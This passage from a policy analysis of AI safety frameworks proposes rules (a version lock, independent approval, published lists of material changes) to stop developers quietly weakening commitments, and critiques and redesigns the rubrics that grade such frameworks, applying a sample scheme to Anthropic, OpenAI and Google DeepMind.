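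There may also be too few qualified reviewers. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic considers broader outside review infeasible for now because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, because reviewers would then know there was demand. METR's willingness to question Anthropic's risk assessment in public is an encouraging sign.

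A reviewer who is often wrong could be worse than a rule that never changes. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer had to be right roughly three times out of four to beat a fixed rule. If good reviewers are scarce, it is safer to tell reviewers to refuse a revision when in doubt.

A developer can get around an approver by choosing a friendly one, by submitting the same request until it succeeds, or, most easily, by never submitting it. Anthropic called its 2025 security change "minor", and a company could likewise describe a weakening as a clarification that needs no approval. The approver should therefore see every edit and decide which ones are material. This seems workable, since the two other Claude models that checked a sample of Zhu's coding agreed with it almost perfectly about which changes were material. Human reviewers might do less well, especially if a company's lawyers are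 arguing that a change isn't material.

### When a developer needs to weaken a safeguard quickly

Sometimes a developer would be right to weaken a safeguard immediately. For example, engineers might discover that a monitoring system required by the framework has a flaw that lets attackers steal the data it collects. Or a new disease might be spreading while a model's biology filter blocks the laboratories trying to understand it. People could die if the developer had to wait two months, or until the next model, to make the change.

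An emergency rule modeled on the one for hazards in drug trials could let a developer suspend a safeguard at once if keeping it posed an immediate danger to people, provided the developer told the approver the same day. The suspension would end after two weeks unless the approver extended it, and a permanent change would have to go through the normal procedure. Losing customers or falling behind a rival wouldn't count as an emergency, because the normal procedure is supposed to resist those pressures.

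A harder case is one where a hostile government is close to building a dangerous model, and a developer might argue that it must relax its own safeguards to help defend against that threat. The argument could be correct, but a company could make it at almost any time, so the developer shouldn't be the only judge. An approver with access to classified information, or a government, would be in a better position to decide.

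A company might also declare one emergency after another. A fixed limit on suspensions without approval would prevent this, but the company could then have to wait for approval if a second real emergency came soon after the first.

### Listing every material change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether each change strengthened or weakened it, in a form readers can check against the text. Developers can meet their current duties in California and the EU with a much more general account. In Zhu's study, even itemised changelogs left 61 percent of material changes at least partly unidentified, compared with 70 percent for ordinary prose announcements.

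A list of changes could have revealed some important ones much earlier. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, replaced one of its commitments to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account of the revision. Most of the argument over the pause commitment came in 2026, when version 3.0 removed what was left of it. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog for its April 2025 revision likewise omits a footnote saying that models made by compressing or fine-tuning a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards.

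Zhu considers a redline enough to meet the proposed duty, because it marks every edit automatically. But as Zhu acknowledges, it doesn't separate the edits that matter from those that don't. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy contains 15 blocks of edits. Six are editorial, such as the new version number, and the other nine produce five material changes. A patient reader could sort these out in an hour. The redline for a complete rewrite would be much harder to sort, because almost every line would be marked. A developer could therefore meet the duty with a redline that is nearly useless.

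Developers should therefore publish both a list of changes and a redline. The list explains what changed, and the redline lets readers check that the list is complete. If a developer keeps its old versions online, outsiders can make a redline themselves in a few minutes, so the list is more useful.

Each entry should also quote the old and new wording, because a short label can mislead. Meta's changelog disclosed only the new label for High models, which makes the change sound like a larger weakening than it was. Under the new text, which Zhu reproduces, Meta can still release a High model only if it has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to that of a Moderate model or lower. Meta is also expected to have strong evidence that those mitigations can withstand attacks.

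Producing a list takes little work. Even the 86 material changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 would take a few people a few days. The bigger drawback for the company is embarrassment, since journalists and rivals can easily use a list of weakened commitments against it. Some developers might respond by writing fewer or vaguer commitments to have less to list later.

Publishing a list can't prevent a company from weakening its framework, however, because the company could still launch a few days later without the safeguard it had deleted.

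### Which rules are enough?

A developer needs three of these rules: the version lock, independent approval under a written evidence test, and a list of material changes that it publishes before they take effect. It doesn't also need a long notice period, because the lock makes a weaker rule wait for the next model. The lock also makes a ban on changes near a threshold unnecessary, so nobody has to decide what counts as near. A complete ban on weakening would preserve bad safeguards and discourage ambitious promises. Changes agreed in advance are useful, but they are approvals that the developer obtains early.

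The developer must also apply the three rules to changes to the rules themselves. Otherwise it could first repeal the lock and then weaken a safeguard. Readers may easily miss such a change. In Zhu's study, developers failed to fully identify 78 percent of material changes to governance commitments, the highest share of any category.

Independent approval is the hardest of the three to arrange. A developer that couldn't find a credible approver could still adopt the lock and the list, which would stop it from quietly changing the rules for a model it was about to release. But those two procedures would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment, because Anthropic acted early and announced the main change. Only an approver could have judged whether Anthropic's reasons were good enough and refused the change if they weren't.

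| Rule | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't check |
|---|---|---|
| List of material changes | Whether it is complete, by comparing the two versions | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Version lock | Which version the developer applied to a model, if it publishes this along with the date of the first test | Whether the date is correct |
| Independent approval | Who approved the change, and any reasons they published | Whether they saw all the evidence or came under pressure |
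| Same procedure for changing these rules | Whether the framework contains it and the developer has followed it in past revisions | Whether the developer will follow it next time |

The date of the first test is the easiest of these to fake, since a developer could falsely claim that it began testing a model the day after it changed the framework. Employees and anyone with access to the company's test logs would know. From 2028, the auditors that Illinois requires could compare the logs with the published date.

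## How should a rubric score a revision clause?

Several organisations grade AI safety frameworks, and their grades could encourage developers to adopt rules like the version lock. But graders currently give most of the credit for revision to developers that promise to keep their frameworks up to date, and they hardly test how easily a developer could weaken a commitment.

### What existing rubrics reward

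*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* has seven criteria, grouped under effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Effectiveness is how well a framework would limit risk if the developer followed it, adherence is how likely the developer is to follow it, and assurance is how well outsiders can check both. Graders give a framework a grade from A to F on each criterion, guided by 21 more specific indicators.

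For Revisions, one of the 21 indicators, graders consider whether the developer continually reviews its framework and updates it where appropriate. Ideally, the developer also states the conditions under which the framework remains valid and the points at which it must update the framework before continuing development or deployment. Alaga and colleagues put this indicator under effectiveness, alongside safety margins, backup measures and stress tests.

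But graders score effectiveness on the assumption that the developer will follow the framework. The risk that a developer will drop a commitment belongs under adherence, and none of the nine adherence indicators covers it. They concern whether the commitments are feasible, whether staff have the incentives and resources to carry them out, and whether anyone monitors the work. A developer that deleted a safeguard from its framework days before launching without it could still get full marks for compliance. Its feasibility grade might even rise, because the framework would contain fewer difficult commitments.

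Two other indicators come closer. One is whether the staff who carry out the framework are protected from interference by, for example, the product team. But a product team that persuades the board to change the framework doesn't need to interfere with those staff. The other is whether independent experts review the framework each time the developer updates it. The experts would probably notice a missing safeguard, but the developer wouldn't need their approval to remove it.

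Stelling and colleagues use 65 more detailed criteria. None is specifically about revision clauses, though four give developers credit for incorporating new risks or updating the framework.

| Criterion | Share of total score | Highest score | Developers scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using surprises from adversarial testing to improve risk models | 0.6% | 10% (NVIDIA) | 12 of 12 |
| Looking for new risks after release | 0.6% | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | 9 of 12 |
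| Adding those new risks to risk models | 0.6% | 75% (Meta) | 10 of 12 |
| Risk culture, which can include continuous updates to the framework | 0.8% | 75% (NVIDIA) | 8 of 12 |

Together these make up less than 3 percent of a developer's total score. Even the risk culture criterion may have little to do with revision in practice. When Stelling and colleagues explain the highest scores for it, they mention safety drills, security training and employee surveys, but not updates to the framework.

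The criterion that comes closest to testing for protection against weakening is about outside experts vetting a developer's tests. Magic, a small AI developer, shared the highest score of 25 percent, partly because its board must approve, with advice from outside experts, any change to the benchmarks it uses as danger thresholds. But this doesn't cover other changes to the framework.

Stelling and colleagues also took marks off when they noticed that a revision had removed something. For example, Google DeepMind scored lower for replacing a fixed evaluation schedule with a promise of "regular" evaluations. The scores therefore reflect some past weakening, but not the developer's freedom to weaken its framework again.

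The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, with a panel of seven experts grading nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. In the 2025 edition, those four were risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. An expert could consider revision under risk governance, but no indicator requires it.

Reviewers on the panel accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of loosening their promises to pause, and advised Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, when it dropped the pause commitment. Google DeepMind's grade fell from C+ to C, although its April revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

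There may be good explanations for both grades. For example, Anthropic had introduced its Risk Reports, and the panel had lost two members and gained one. But readers can't tell how much the lost commitment counted, because each expert chose how to weight the indicators and gave one grade for the whole subject, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

### What the scores miss

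Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. This is a serious weakness for scoring revision clauses, since a promised review can end in weaker safeguards. They gave Anthropic 75 percent for having an oversight body outside its board, partly because the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes, although the trust can't block them.

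Scores also go out of date. Microsoft got 90 percent, the highest score, for explaining its governance to the public, partly because it had promised to review its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed the promise to at least every twelve months.

Anthropic's case matters more because it came first overall. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of its policy and gave it 50 percent for its commitment to pause, the joint highest score. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. With a zero for pausing and its other scores unchanged, Anthropic's total would have fallen from about 34.3 to 32.6 percent, behind OpenAI's 33.3. Version 3.0 might deserve some credit for its narrower promises to delay, so the ranking might not change. But the table still puts Anthropic first partly because of a commitment it has since removed.

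Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. The Future of Life Institute likewise states that it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five weeks before version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect. Zhu recommends that graders always state which version they scored and score the framework again when the developer revises it.

Finally, a developer may handle revisions much better or worse than its clause suggests. Anthropic, for example, revises its policy often, though it hasn't promised a fixed schedule. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text, because a good practice that a company describes in a research paper may be a one-off. They acknowledge that this can give too high a score to a developer that doesn't keep its promises, such as xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its test results.

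They also report a case in which the history matters a lot. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI may have had a good reason to drop them, and it may never have intended a draft to govern Grok 4. But someone who graded only the August text would not have known that xAI had removed the thresholds.

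### A scheme with three grades

The following scheme is only an illustration. No organisation uses it, and nobody has tested it. It gives a developer separate grades for:

- **adaptation**, or how well its revision clause would bring new risks into the framework
- **protection**, or how hard it would be for the developer to weaken a commitment
- **record**, or how the developer has used its power to revise over the past two years.

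Graders would score adaptation and protection using only the text now in force. Each adaptation grade from C upwards also includes all the requirements of the grade below it.

| Grade | Adaptation | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer looks for risks that aren't on its list and publishes the result of every review, even if it changes nothing | All three main rules: a version lock, a list of material changes published before they take effect, and independent approval under a written evidence test |
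| B | It reviews the framework both at fixed intervals and after stated events, and stops work while a necessary part is missing | Two of the three rules |
| C | It reviews the framework at fixed intervals or after a stated event | One of the three rules |
| D | It promises updates without a date or a stated event | None of the three, but the developer must publish each new version and explain what changed |
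| F | It makes no promise to review or update | The developer can weaken a commitment without telling the public |

A rule counts towards protection only if the developer would have to follow the same rule to repeal it. Protection falls by one grade if the developer has another way to relax a safeguard, such as a competitor clause, and alone decides whether it may do so.

The record depends on four questions:

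- Did the developer publish an account of every revision?
- Could readers fully identify at least half of the material changes from those accounts?
- Did the developer avoid weakening any commitment that was about to apply to a particular model, unless it had new evidence?
- Did it keep the framework up to date with what its models could do?

Four yeses would earn an A, three a B, two a C, one a D and none an F. Graders would answer yes only if public evidence supported it, which would give developers a reason to publish details such as the date they first tested each model. A developer that has never revised its framework, as is the case for five of the twelve in Zhu's study, would get no grade for its record.

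### Why good adaptation can't make up for poor protection

A developer can earn a good grade for adaptation through promises such as a duty to stop work until a missing standard exists. These promises are also commitments, so a developer whose commitments are poorly protected can delete them.

Averaging the grades for adaptation and protection can hide a failure in protection. Suppose an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. A developer with a B for adaptation and an F for protection would average 1.5, while one with two Ds would average 1. Readers would conclude that the first developer's framework was more reliable, even though that developer could abandon every promise that earned it the B without telling anyone.

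Alaga and colleagues recognised the general problem in 2024. They pointed out that a framework with top marks on most criteria would still not be praiseworthy if it failed on credibility and robustness. They recommended against a single overall grade, but suggested in a footnote that anyone who wanted one could multiply the three groups together:

(*w*₁ × effectiveness) × (*w*₂ × adherence) × (*w*₃ × assurance)

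If an F is worth zero, an F in any group brings the whole score down to zero. The weights in this formula can't affect the ranking, because multiplying them out gives *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃ × effectiveness × adherence × assurance, which changes every developer's score by the same factor. Graders who thought adherence mattered most would have to use exponents instead, for example by squaring the adherence score.

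Multiplication would also be too harsh on a framework with strong protection and no provision for review. In the earlier worked example, a safeguard that the developer could never drop was worth more to society than one it could drop freely. A rigid framework will become outdated, but its commitments bind the developer until then.

Anyone who needs a single grade for a revision clause could therefore average the grades for adaptation and protection, capping the result at the protection grade. A developer with an F for adaptation and an A for protection would get a C, while one with the reverse would get an F. The developer's record of past revisions should stay separate from this grade, because the executives who handled those revisions responsibly may have left by the next one.

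### Grading Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

| Framework | Adaptation | Protection | Record | Single grade for the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | D | D | C | D |
| OpenAI, version 2 | B | F | D | F |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | C | F | C | F |

Anthropic gets a D for adaptation because it promises continual updates but sets no fixed interval. The grade is harsh, since Anthropic revises its policy more often than the other developers, but the current text would let future management leave the policy unchanged for years.

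It also gets a D for protection. Anthropic must publish each new version and a changelog, but it doesn't have to do so in advance, and nobody outside the board has to approve a change. The redlines don't count because Anthropic publishes them voluntarily. Two amendments would raise the grade to a B. One would require Anthropic to publish a full list of material changes in advance, and the other would let the trust veto any weakening that failed a written evidence test. Both rules would also have to cover their own repeal.

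Anthropic meets two of the rubric's criteria. It has published an account of every revision, and when it announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, its policy already set out what would follow. It fails the timing criterion because it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

Readers could identify roughly half of the changes. They could fully identify only 28 of the 86 in version 3.0, but Anthropic published redlines for five other revisions in this period, and a redline shows every change. If those five revisions contained a total of 30 material changes, readers could identify exactly half. Zhu checked only one of the five and found five material changes, which suggests a total of about 25 and would put Anthropic slightly below half.

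**OpenAI** does well on adaptation. It promises a yearly review, reconsiders its list of dangers when it learns something significant, and must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards. It misses an A because it doesn't have to publish the results of its reviews. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework included a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk, which the current framework omits.

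The grade for protection is much lower. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for having a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. But OpenAI doesn't need the committee's approval before it weakens a commitment, and the committee has no written test for when to object. This arrangement earns a D at most, and the competitor clause lowers it to an F because OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the conditions.

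Someone who considered those conditions strict enough could leave the grade at D. I would still lower it, because OpenAI decides how strictly to interpret the conditions.

OpenAI gets only one yes, for publishing a changelog. Readers could fully identify 18 of the 42 changes in its 2025 revision, and there is too little public evidence to tell how close its models were at the time to the thresholds it changed. The framework also fell behind its models, because Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had written a standard for that level. OpenAI's stricter conduct in 2026 should count toward a grade for safety practice rather than for revision.

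**Google DeepMind** promises a review at least once a year, which earns a C for adaptation. It gets an F for protection. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without clarifying whether these bodies advise or oversee. Google DeepMind can also take competitors' models into account when deciding whether to release its own.

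Its record gets a yes for publishing accounts of its revisions and another for adding coverage of new dangers such as manipulation. Readers could fully identify only 22 of the 59 changes in its last two revisions.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic get the same grade for their records, but they fail on timing for different reasons. Outsiders know that Anthropic made its change close to a release it affected, but not how close Google DeepMind's models were to the thresholds it revised. Graders should publish the four answers along with the letter grade. Otherwise, Anthropic would seem to get no credit for being more open.

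### Would this reward developers for promising less?

A developer that promises little has little to weaken. Cohere, which came last in Stelling and colleagues' ratings with 8 percent, sets no danger thresholds or safeguard standards in its framework, so it could keep a clean record indefinitely. Anthropic, by contrast, failed on timing because it had set a demanding security standard in the first place.

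The scheme partly reduces this problem. It doesn't count revisions or weakenings, so a developer could weaken ten commitments and keep an A for its record if it listed the changes, had evidence for them and kept up with its models. Graders could also refuse to give a protection grade to a framework with no definite commitments, since there would be nothing to protect.

These measures don't help with a framework that makes a few easy promises and protects them perfectly. Graders should always publish the grade for revision next to a grade for the commitments. Stelling and colleagues already give lower scores for phrases like "may consider", so their ratings could serve as the second grade. Readers could then see that a developer with an A for revision and 8 percent for its commitments has firmly promised very little.

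A rubric could still discourage companies that care about their grades from making ambitious promises. Before a company made a difficult promise, a cautious lawyer would point out that it might later have to weaken the promise in public. An end date would make this less of a problem, because a promise that expires on schedule hasn't been weakened. Graders would have to check that the company set the end date at the time it made the promise.

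### Would graders agree?

Graders would often have to judge whether a change weakens a commitment, and Zhu's results suggest that they could do this fairly consistently. Two other Claude models checked a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu had classified 85 percent of the changes to existing commitments in that sample as weakenings, and the models classified 78 and 77 percent that way. The models considered 52 and 55 percent of changes unclear, compared with Zhu's 58 percent.

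Differences of this size would matter only in close cases. Even if Zhu had missed six percentage points of clear disclosure in OpenAI's revision, readers could have identified only 49 percent of the changes instead of 43, still less than half. Anthropic is close enough to the cutoff that another grader might give its record a B. But these differences were between models from one company applying the same written instructions, so human experts might disagree much more.

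Experts can also disagree about facts. Stelling and colleagues list a "lack of justification" among the faults of Anthropic's 2025 security change, although Anthropic published reasons for it. They may have meant that the reasons were poor, which is a fair but separate criticism.

Broader ratings also differ. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, scored Google DeepMind far above Meta, at 20 percent to 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating measures, since theirs covers only what developers promise in their frameworks. This is a reason to score adaptation, protection and record separately, so that readers can see what a disagreement is about.

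Two people should grade each framework separately before comparing results. They should then publish the passages they relied on and let the developer point out mistakes. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 of their scores, so others can challenge them. Alaga and colleagues also suggest a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework, discuss their reasons in a workshop and can then revise their grades. A Delphi study takes longer, and some experts may follow the most prominent participant.

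### Could developers write to the rubric?

If a developer adopts a version lock to get a better grade, the rubric has worked. But a developer could also adopt rules that meet the rubric's wording without serving its purpose. For example, it could start the lock at the final test before release, hide three serious weakenings in a list of 200 trivial edits, or appoint an "independent" approval board whose members depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

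Knowing what graders want probably helps a developer score well. SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' ratings, contributed to G42's framework and disclosed this. G42 ranked third of the twelve developers overall and first for its use of outside auditors. Its commitments may well be good, but a company with equally good practices and no such advice might have described them less usefully for graders.

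Graders can prevent some of this by defining their terms. For example, the lock should count only if it starts with the first test for dangerous abilities. But graders can't foresee every trick, so they should mark a grade for protection as provisional until the developer has revised its framework under the new rules. They could then see whether the lock held and whether the approver ever refused a request. An approver that never refused may still be independent if the developer submitted only good requests, so graders would need to read the approver's reasons.

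A developer could also improve its record by waiting, since a bad revision stops counting after two years. Graders should keep old ratings online so that readers can find the longer history.

### When should graders update a rating?

Graders should rescore a framework whenever the developer publishes a new version. When Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study by Stelling and colleagues, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and checked that their scores for other developers were still consistent. This is much less work than starting again. For example, when Anthropic limited some unredacted Risk Reports to a smaller group of employees in version 3.4, graders could have kept the scores for adaptation and protection and updated only the record.

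Graders should save a copy of the text they scored and regularly compare it with the one online, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already runs a tracker called AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits, including unannounced ones, to AI companies' policies.

Some events should lead to a new rating even if the text stays the same. If a developer invokes a competitor clause, graders will learn how it interprets the conditions. If the membership of an approving body changes, the body may no longer be independent. If a model reaches a threshold for which the developer has no standard, graders should record that immediately. A rating of OpenAI from July 2026 would have been a few weeks too early to include this.

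If no such event occurs, an annual update would be enough to remove revisions more than two years old and check whether the developer kept to its review schedule. Until graders finish an update, they should mark the old rating as out of date and name the version it covers. They will need to do this for OpenAI's grades above as soon as the company publishes the rewrite it announced in August. If the new text drops the duty to halt at Critical, OpenAI will lose its B for adaptation.
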